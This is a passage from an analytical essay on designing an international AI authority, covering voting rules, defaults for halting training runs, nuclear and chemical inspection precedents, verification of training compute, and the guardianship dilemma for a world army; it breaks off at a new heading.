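Most voting rules leave things as they are unless enough members vote for a change. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this for trade disputes when it opened in 1995. Under the previous system, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Under the new rule, called reverse consensus, members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the winning country's agreement, which makes adoption almost automatic.

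In Coleman's terms, a reverse-consensus rule with 15 members would let a ruling stand under 32,767 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, all except a unanimous vote against it. The members would have almost no control over individual rulings, while the people who write the rulings would gain a great deal of power, so control would depend on who appoints them.

After the 1995 reform removed each country's veto over WTO dispute rulings, members still appointed judges to the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them could block an appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. A losing country could then keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the appeal would stay pending. The United States had in effect restored the veto without changing the voting rule for disputes.

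The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets inspections of suspected sites go ahead unless a large majority of its executive council votes to stop them. An AI authority could adopt either rule, but it would need a way to fill vacancies when members disagree, such as letting inspectors and judges stay in office until their successors arrive.

### Do majority votes produce more decisions?

The effect of voting rules in practice is a separate question. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) covers a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional. It counts the decisions each organisation's main intergovernmental body made every year from 1980 to 2011. Because the European Union adopts hundreds a year and the International Whaling Commission a dozen or fewer, the study compares each organisation with its own past.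 A short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and a long-term index with the average of all earlier years.

They then used regressions to relate these indices to each organisation's rules the previous year. The regressions controlled for lasting differences between organisations, events that affected all of them in a particular year, and factors such as membership and staff numbers.

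Organisations that used more majority voting tended to make more decisions in the long run. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile on pooling was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index. For comparison, a rise of 0.04 in the European Union's index between 2010 and 2011 meant about 120 more decisions. Majority voting alone had no clear effect on the short-term index.

International bodies that delegated more to independent staff and courts made fewer decisions. A similar move between quartiles lowered the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the whaling commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. The researchers suggest that governments may have to spend time and money supervising the bodies they have empowered.

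The effect of access for outsiders, such as companies, campaign groups and scientists, depended on the voting rule, and access had no clear effect by itself. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile on access reduced the long-term index by 0.17 in organisations with the least majority voting and raised it by 0.24 in those with the most. This is probably because outsiders' expertise helps little if one government can block whatever they contribute. Delegation also had better results where outsiders had very wide access.

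These findings give moderate support to majority voting. The long-term effect lost statistical significance when the researchers stopped controlling for events in particular years or for lasting differences between organisations. Governments that already want to cooperate may also be more willing to accept majority votes, which would make the rule look more effective than it is. Sommerer and colleagues counted decisions but did not measure whether they solved problems, and an AI authority could pass many resolutions without stopping a dangerous training run.

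Many organisations that formally allow majority votes may rarely hold them. Gould (2016), who coded the decision rules of 219 organisations, found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making and argues that it makes organisations more opaque. Citizens can learn from an open vote whether their government opposed a halt, but they may never learn who objected to a proposal that was dropped for lack of consensus. The "consensus-based" framework for AI that China has called for would have this problem even if consensus meant only that nobody objected aloud.

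### Starting a dangerous training run and halting one

The rule for starting a dangerous activity can be very different from the rule for stopping it. Leech recounts Coleman's example of farmers whose land borders a stream. Any one of them can pollute it alone, but stopping the pollution will probably take a majority vote. AI training is similar today in that a company can start a run once it has the chips and its government doesn't object, but no international body can hold a vote to stop it.

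An authority could keep this default and let runs go ahead unless members vote to stop them, or it could forbid runs above a certain size unless members vote to allow them. For an authority with 15 members and the Security Council's voting rules, the table shows how many of the possible voting results would leave a proposed run blocked.

| Votes needed to change the default | Run goes ahead by default | Run is forbidden by default |
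|---|---|---|
| Any nine of 15 | 30.4% | 69.6% |
| Nine of 15, including all five permanent members | 2.6% | 97.4% |

Vetoes make a halt very unlikely if training is allowed by default, and almost certain if training is banned unless members vote to allow it. A government that wants to restrict training should therefore care more about the default than about the exact number of votes required.

If training runs go ahead by default, the companies that want to do them and the states that host those companies benefit most. A host state with a veto can block every halt to its own companies' runs. Other countries share the danger, and some may also share the benefits if the model turns out to be safe.

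Prohibition by default helps countries that fear the technology and have no leading developers. It also helps a company that already has a powerful model, since its competitors need permission to catch up. A state with a veto could refuse permission to a rival's company for commercial reasons and call the decision a safety measure. The United States and China might then block each other's training runs, or agree to approve them, while a Brazilian company waited for approval from both countries.

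The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty combines the strict and lenient defaults awkwardly. The United States and China must both agree before a medium-sized training run can start, and both must also agree before the coalition can find a member in breach. Either country could therefore block a run that a company had reported openly, and could also block a finding that it had itself trained in secret.

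Coleman's example of a fire alarm suggests a different rule for urgent cases. Anyone in a building can raise the alarm alone, because waiting for a majority could be fatal and a false alarm usually does little harm. An AI authority could let any one member pause a run for a few days. A rival might abuse this power by using it repeatedly, so the authority could limit each member to one pause a year, or charge a member for the delay if its evidence proved worthless.

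When the pause was due to end, the country that raised the alarm would need nine votes to extend it if the run resumed by default. If the pause continued by default, the company's government would need nine votes to lift it. Continuing the pause by default makes sense when the run could cause irreversible harm and inspectors have specific evidence of danger, because a wrongly delayed company can still finish its model later. When there is only a vague suspicion, resuming by default is fairer, because otherwise one hostile government and six allies could keep a harmless run on hold indefinitely.

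## Inspection and the use of what inspectors learn

A member that wants to keep a training run on hold needs evidence of danger, and the authority's inspectors would usually have to supply it. An authority's first real power is therefore information. Long before it can order a halt, its reports can lead governments to impose sanctions, lift them or go to war.

The information inspectors collect is the first thing the authority may be tempted to misuse. An inspector who checks whether a data centre keeps to a training limit may also learn how the company trains its models, which ministry uses them and where the building gets its electricity. A competitor could copy the training method, and an air force could add the building to its list of targets. Governments that lend staff to the authority will want to know what those people have seen.

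### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked nuclear programmes for more than sixty years. Its checks, called safeguards, start with consent. As Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains, joining the agency does not oblige a state to accept them, so each state has to conclude a separate agreement. In July 2021, 177 states had comprehensive agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material, according to the IAEA (2021). Each step of the process asks something different of the state:

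1. Declaration. The state reports all its nuclear material and lists every nuclear facility, including empty ones and those still under construction.
2. Material accounting. The state keeps books on what enters and leaves each part of its programme, and lets the agency make its own measurements.
3. Routine inspection. The state admits inspectors to agreed points in declared facilities, where they audit the books, attach seals and install cameras.
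4. Additional Protocol. A state that has signed this extra agreement opens the rest of its fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and every building on its nuclear sites.
5. Special inspection. The state gives access to further information or places when the agency considers what it has inadequate.
6. Referral. The state must take any urgent step that the agency's Board of Governors demands. If the Board finds that the agency can't rule out a diversion of material, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

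Material accounting works like a stocktake. For each area of a plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 514 kg. Six kilograms are missing. If the measurements could be wrong by 9 kg, inspectors can't tell whether someone took the plutonium or the scales were slightly off. The agency has traditionally worried about amounts above 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, and a 9 kg error could hide the loss of that much.

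Inspectors also cannot learn from a state's books about material it never entered in them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq could reject individual inspectors, and it usually refused visas to those without a Soviet or East European passport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. Inspectors spent two days at most checking three reactors and a storage shed at an enormous site. At the time, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. After the programme was discovered, the Board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

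The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. According to the IAEA, inspectors usually have to give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work. In return, the agency is not allowed to check everything "mechanistically or systematically", according to the protocol text quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. By July 2021, 131 of the 177 states had a protocol in force.

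#### When a state refuses

In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency analyzed North Korea's nuclear waste and found that it did not match the plutonium the country had declared, which suggested that North Korea had made more than it admitted. American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings that looked like waste stores. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused to let inspectors in.

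In February 1993 the IAEA's director general requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, a measure the agency had never before used on an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's Board found it in breach and referred it to the Security Council. A week later the director general said the agency would consider arrangements to protect any military secrets at the two sites. The Council called on North Korea to comply in May, but by the IAEA's account the agency never got a complete picture of the country's nuclear activities. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002.

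The procedure turned a refusal into a formal breach, which gave other governments more to act on than a suspicion, but it could not get inspectors into the buildings. Iran is a more recent example. The Board referred it to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's key sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% a bomb needs. The agency does not know what has happened to that uranium since.

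An AI authority could copy the nuclear inspection rule on private operators. Rockwood writes that if a company turns inspectors away and its government does not or cannot get them in, the government is in breach. The authority should be more cautious about copying the treatment of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Those states choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw them by notifying the agency. If the United States and China obtained the same privilege for AI, inspectors could visit almost everyone except the leading developers.

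### Inspection at a rival's request

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any site on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. This is called a challenge inspection.

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. It must decide within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In 2020 the Council condemned Syria's chemical attacks by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That majority would have been two votes short of blocking an inspection.

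The accused state can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If the state keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that the object has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

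No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never asked for one. After a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory". According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has dealt with shortcomings in other ways, from informal clarification to technical help.

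Accusers probably also hold back because requesting an inspection is risky. A government may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and inspectors who arrive after a clean-up may find nothing, which would make the accused look innocent. The accused could then demand an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China must both agree to a challenge inspection. The rule for chemical weapons inspections would be much better for a member that suspects either of them. But an AI company could delete the files of a forbidden training run in far less time than it takes to clean a chemical plant, so inspectors' right to arrive quickly would be of limited use unless someone had already stored records where the company could not change them.

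### How spies used UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the Gulf War to disarm Iraq, had much more intrusive powers than the IAEA. It also depended heavily on national governments. According to the Global Policy Forum, it had no UN budget for years and relied on contributions, especially from the United States, and it borrowed its experts from dozens of countries.

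Iraq hid weapons and documents, so UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the security units that were moving them. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. The United States helped intercept and decode the messages.

In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported that information from the operation had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. A US spokesman denied that intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change Iraq's regime.

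A second, more serious allegation came from Gellman (1999), who reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had also used the commission without its knowledge. UNSCOM had cameras and other monitors at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. American technicians who built the relays hid antennas in them to record ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

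The evidence for this second operation is weaker. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents describing the classified programme, and American spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny it. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi agents were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed an extra antenna. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if it was true, the two of them had "been played for suckers".

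Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the scandal. But the scandal made it much harder for inspectors to return, because Iraq had long called them spies and now had good evidence for part of the charge. Butler decided not to seek another term, and Russia demanded UNSCOM's abolition. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but Iraq did not admit the new commission's inspectors until November 2002. As a result, the world had almost no independent way to check claims about Iraq's weapons for nearly four years.

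### Keeping inspectors from working for someone else

The authority should employ and pay its inspectors itself. In 1999, a UN panel that reviewed Iraqi disarmament recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Hiring its own inspectors would be hard for an AI authority because most people who understand frontier training work for a few companies, at salaries that an international body can't match. It would probably have to recruit some of them anyway, bar them from inspecting former employers and limit how soon they could return to those companies.

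Equipment also needs independent checks. Gellman reports that some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed bursts of radio signals but could not identify the source. An authority could bring several identical devices to a site and let the host country pick one to install and another to dismantle. Experts from rival states could examine the design in advance. But if the story of the hidden antennas is true, a host can open a device repeatedly and still miss what is inside it.

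Intelligence should flow mainly in one direction. States could give inspectors tips, but inspectors would not give raw findings in return. North Korea shows why the authority needs tips and how it should use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used satellite images it had been given to decide where to look, but its own measurements had already raised the same doubts. An authority that relied on one country's tips without checking them would mostly investigate that country's enemies. The drawback of a one-way rule is that some governments will share less if they get nothing back.

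The IAEA already has strict rules for storing and sharing what it learns. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) lets inspectors collect only the minimum they need and forbids the agency to pass it to any state. Iran can also ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its premises, so that no copy has to leave the country. However, the agency may give its Board information that the Board needs, and the Board consists of governments. An AI authority could limit what governments learn this way by giving its board findings instead of files and logging everyone who opens a file.

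Such rules would have done little against the hidden antennas, because the people who built them did not seek UNSCOM's permission. A safer system would collect less information, so that inspectors had less to leak.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

An AI inspector would need to know how many advanced chips a country has and where they are, what training runs those chips have performed, how the resulting models did in safety tests, and what has gone wrong when people used them.

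Chip inventories are the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those factories' sales records with the number of chips they count in data centres. To check safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the company tested the same model it released. Incident reports are harder to check because no instrument detects an accident that a company conceals. To find one, inspectors would need access to the company's logs or employees willing to talk.

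*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, divides inspectors' work into two parts, much as the IAEA does. To check that a declaration is correct, inspectors confirm that the company trained its models as it claims and that the test results are genuine. To check that it is complete, they account for all the work done in known data centres and look for hidden ones.

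The researchers consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Their methods could therefore be used to police frontier training, but would not reliably find the clusters of just over 16 chips that the draft treaty would place under monitoring.

Accounting for computation has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in total in a month. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a 4% error in inspectors' estimate of the total could hide a forbidden run. In a data centre ten times the size, a 0.4% error would be enough. Inspectors of very large sites would therefore need to know what the chips were computing as well as how many operations they performed.

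### Confirming one fact without exposing the rest

A company could let inspectors check a training run without showing them the model. Baker and colleagues discuss several versions of this idea, and a simple one might work as follows:

1. During training, the company saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the code and data it used between them. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file but doesn't reveal its contents.
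2. Inspectors later choose some segments of the run at random. A small computing cluster, which both sides guard, repeats the training in those segments.
3. The cluster compares each result with the company's next snapshot and reports only whether they match.

Inspectors would confirm that the training run was the one the company had declared, without the model's weights, code or data leaving the guarded cluster. They would need to repeat only a small part of the training. If a company had falsified 5% of the training segments, checking 60 at random would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

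This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the check, which researchers can't yet guarantee. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data designed to fool such checks among the unsolved problems. Repeated calculations on AI chips can also differ slightly, so the cluster would have to distinguish harmless differences from cheating. The company might also have run something else on chips it didn't mention, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the data centre.

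The six methods that Baker and colleagues describe differ greatly in how soon states could use them.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Needs more secure designs; states may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but needs new equipment and software |
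| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, while a trusted cluster rechecks the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready to introduce; depends on employees' loyalties |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Has precedents; fails if staff lie well |
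| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already exists; other states can't easily check the results |

Baker and colleagues think that each method, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that states could combine them so that if one failed, another would still work. But they expect that cheats could get around the three hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. They have not built the system they describe, and their paper has not had formal peer review.

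The methods that protect secrets best are therefore the least ready. An authority that started work now would rely mainly on employees and national intelligence agencies, as UNSCOM did. It could reduce the risk of leaking secrets by setting narrow rules on what whistleblowers may disclose and to whom. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run would still do so at great personal risk, and an American intelligence report about that run would probably not persuade the Chinese government.

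Better hardware would ease the conflict between knowledge and intrusion but not end it. A network tap that copies everything passing between chips is also an ideal place to steal a model, so both sides would have to trust the device instead of the inspector. That is an improvement, because rival engineers can take a device apart but can't examine an inspector's loyalties. But the alleged antennas in Iraq were hidden in this kind of equipment, and AI chips are far more complex than a radio relay. If the same hardware could also shut chips down remotely, whoever controlled it would have power over the chips as well as information about their use.

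Technical methods can also check compliance only with rules that are stated precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify a company's full argument that a model is safe. Inspectors could correctly confirm that a training run stayed below its limit and still miss that the model was dangerous. Testing the model itself would assess the danger more directly, but inspectors would also learn more about what the model can do, including how it might help with a cyberattack.

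Governments have so far done more of this testing than any other kind of inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, as Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, noted in July 2026. No international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Accascina proposes a small UN testing unit that would ask companies for the access they already give the two governments. The unit would be quick to set up and would give other countries a share of the results, but a company could end its cooperation whenever a test became inconvenient.

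The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes compulsory verification only for the most capable systems, based on monitoring computation. This would keep inspectors out of most companies. For this to work, the United States and China would both have to open their largest data centres to inspectors, and they would have more reason to agree if their engineers had already tested the monitoring equipment together by trying to break it.

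## Enforcement and armed force

Monitoring equipment can show that a government is breaking an agreement but can't make it stop. If the government refuses to shut down a forbidden data centre, other states can cut off its trade or its supply of chips. But sanctions can take years to work, and a training run may need only a few months. The last resort is force, which could come from the armies of member states, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, or from the authority's own army. People have been designing armies of the second kind since the 1940s, mostly because of nuclear weapons.

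### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, but a weaker army leaves the government exposed to its enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, which made up nearly 9% of all changes of leader.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a coup isn't worth the risk if the government's enemy is dangerous enough, because a general who seizes power also takes over the government's enemies. For example, officers in Mali overthrew their president in 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, and the new rulers still had to deal with the rebels. The argument contradicts the usual view that a coup becomes more likely when a more dangerous enemy forces a government to build a bigger army.

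In their model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then chooses whether to attempt a coup, and whoever ends up in charge has to fight an outside threat of size T. The army's strength, S, is its resources multiplied by the general's competence, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general and his present position is worth b, while losing either fight leaves him with nothing. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c.

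A loyal general has to win one fight, so he can expect b × S/(S + T). A disloyal one has to win two, so he can expect S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c. Comparing the two shows that he stays loyal as long as

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)].

Once an army is strong enough to tempt its general into disloyalty, making it stronger means it takes a bigger outside threat to keep him loyal.

In their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30, make the general 16 times as competent as the ruler, and compare threats of 1 and 4. Against a threat of 4, the ruler's best army has a strength of 4, and it stays loyal. Against a threat of 1, she would like a strength of 3, but anything above about 2.2 would tempt the general to attempt a coup, so she stops there. She never faces a coup if she knows how large the threat is. The table shows what happens when she is sure of her estimate, whether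 or not it is right.

| Threat the ruler expects | Actual threat | Army's strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | Loyal; 69% chance of defeating the threat |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Loyal; 50% chance of defeating the threat |
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 | Loyal; 35% chance of defeating the threat |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Coup, with an 80% chance of success |

Generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do, because studying the enemy is part of their job. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a coup happens only when the ruler overestimates the threat and the general knows it. They conclude that the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about threats rather than from the threats themselves.

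The evidence for this is limited. Other studies have found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises, which fits the model but has other possible explanations. McMahon and Slantchev traced what happened to 27 senior Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of them, which supports the model's prediction that rulers want competent generals even in peacetime. But this evidence comes from one country and does little to explain why armies stay loyal.

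If the model is right, general disarmament would make a world authority's army less likely to stay loyal, because it would no longer face a large enemy. With the same values and no outside threat, the general would stay loyal only if his army were at most about 1.2 times as strong as the authority's own guards. His staff would also know more than member governments about who was secretly rearming or training a forbidden AI model, and they could exaggerate the danger to get a bigger budget.

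The authority could divide its forces to make a coup harder. De Bruin reports in *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep other armed units outside the military's command, though she warns of possible downsides. For a world authority, one downside would be that two commands might interfere with each other during an emergency.

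Soldiers can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies can often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler. An army of national contingents would have a similar weakness. French troops, for example, might ignore an order to attack a data centre in France.

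### The atomic plans of 1946

The first serious plan to control nuclear weapons tried to make a large international army unnecessary. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked a board of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control the technology. The board published its answer that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). People now call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board.

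The board didn't think inspection would be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Governments could still have ordinary power stations, which the authority would license, inspect and supply with "denatured" fuel. The board wrongly believed that nobody could use this fuel for weapons.

The authority would spread its plants across many countries to create a strategic balance. Suppose ten countries each had three plants. A government that seized the three on its territory would openly break the agreement, and the other nine countries would still have 27. They could start making bombs at the same time, so the seizure would give nobody a decisive lead. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan that enforcement relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate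 punishment.

This design also limited what the authority could do to its members, since their armies could always reach its most dangerous property. If the agreement broke down, an arms race would follow, even if all countries started out equal. The United States would also lose its lead sooner under this design. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board accepted this because it thought the American monopoly would inevitably end.

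Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, wanted something tougher. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his main changes:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
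- No member of the Security Council could use its veto in atomic matters.
- Private companies would take over mining and refining.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

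The Soviet Union also distrusted the body that would impose punishments. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so without a veto the Soviet government could expect to lose important votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet support, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

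#### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have been enough to make it fail. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose both before he decided whether to continue.

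Inspection was another obstacle, because inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have learned where American bombers could strike the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Neither government wanted a deal very much either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they thought Soviet industry was backward and short of good uranium. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and suggest that success would have required very different circumstances, such as two superpowers already equally armed.

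They also call the veto that Baruch fought over "probably strategically worthless", because the only real sanction against the Soviet Union was war. The United States could start a war without the Council's permission, and no vote could force it to fight one it didn't want.

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from the plan's failure that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single monopoly on the technology. That is plausible, but one failed negotiation is weak evidence for it. AI could be even harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead its development and that it appears harder to verify. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops mattering. Spreading data centres across countries,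 as the board wanted to do with atomic plants, would therefore reassure members less, because even a short lead might be decisive.

### Designs for a world force

The founders of the UN intended the Security Council to have troops at its disposal. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members promised to sign agreements that would make soldiers, bases and other help available when the Council called for them. The military chiefs of the five permanent members began negotiating the terms in 1946, but they disagreed about the force's size, where it should be based, and whether each of the five should contribute equally. The talks had stalled by 1948, and no country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The Council still has to ask governments to volunteer troops each time, so governments keep control of their soldiers and the UN can't count on having any.

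Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a much stronger force in their 1958 book *World Peace Through World Law*. Their plan required every country to disarm down to the level of a police force. A UN Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 full-time volunteers would then keep order, with a larger reserve behind it. They added several limits:

- Citizens of any one country could make up no more than 3% of the force.
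- Recruits would come mainly from smaller countries.
- The force would have bases in many parts of the world, so that no region held most of it.
- A separate agency would store its nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly could release them only if someone had used such a weapon or was about to.

Under the 3% rule, a plot would need soldiers from at least 17 countries to include a majority of the force. This protects well against capture by one state, but much less against the force's own officers, who might become more loyal to each other than to any government after twenty years of serving together. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the safest commanders are the ones who gain most from the existing order. In a world authority, those might be officers from its most powerful members, whom everyone else would have the most reason to distrust.

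#### A world controlled by the UN

*A World Effectively Controlled by the United Nations* (Bloomfield, 1962), a study for the US State Department, took the idea further. It described a force of 500,000 people, recruited individually, with 50 to 100 nuclear missiles on land and under the sea. The missiles would have an average yield of one megaton, many times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The UN could also raise taxes and inspect any country without restriction. To control all this, Bloomfield wanted a legislature with two chambers, a separate executive and a larger system of international courts.

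Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, described such a world but did not predict it. He called the idea "fantastic" and doubted that Americans would vote their armed forces out of existence. The countries that held power would also want safeguards, including weighted votes, to stop the poorer majority from taking it. He thought a limited world government might take 25 to 50 years if the communist countries changed peacefully, but could come at any time after a "series of sudden, nasty, and traumatic shocks".

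Bloomfield also assumed that nobody would invent a device that let one person or a small group terrorise the world. If someone did, he thought, centralising military power might be meaningless. People who worry about AI often fear this kind of technology. A world army could destroy a data centre, but it couldn't recover a dangerous model that someone had already copied and sent abroad.

#### Deterring without dominating

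In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) examined how such a force would deal with major industrial powers after disarmament. He warned readers not to expect much success in finding an ideal strategy for it, since finding one for the United States or the Soviet Union was hard enough. He had argued a year earlier that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so a crisis could turn into a race to rearm.

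That race suggests one way a force could deter a large country without being able to rule it. The force would need to be strong enough to destroy a few weapons factories before they produced much, so that a government planning to cheat would expect to lose quickly. It would also need to be too weak to win a long war against several industrial countries that had time to rearm, which would give a general reason to expect eventual defeat if he tried to use it to rule the world.

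The balance would be delicate, because a general could use the same early advantage to occupy factories and stop anyone from rearming. Nuclear weapons would make this much easier. Half a million soldiers could hardly occupy the United States and the Soviet Union at once, but 50 missiles could threaten the cities of disarmed countries until they gave in. Clark and Sohn's rule that a different agency should hold the warheads is therefore one of the most valuable checks in these designs.

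A world force would also need plans for fighting its own members, including those that paid for it. Schelling observed that some contingencies were too politically sensitive for NATO to acknowledge or plan for. He left open who would command the force, but mentioned the possibility that a distrustful political body might appoint generals to command on alternate days, as Rome did during Hannibal's invasion. According to ancient historians, one of those generals led the army into the disaster at Cannae on his day in command.

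An AI authority might manage with a much smaller force, since a few hundred soldiers could cut the power to a data centre in a country that couldn't resist. They couldn't do that safely in the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips. A small force would therefore be useful mainly against countries with small AI programmes, and a larger one would still face the danger of nuclear retaliation.

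### Judging an attack before and after

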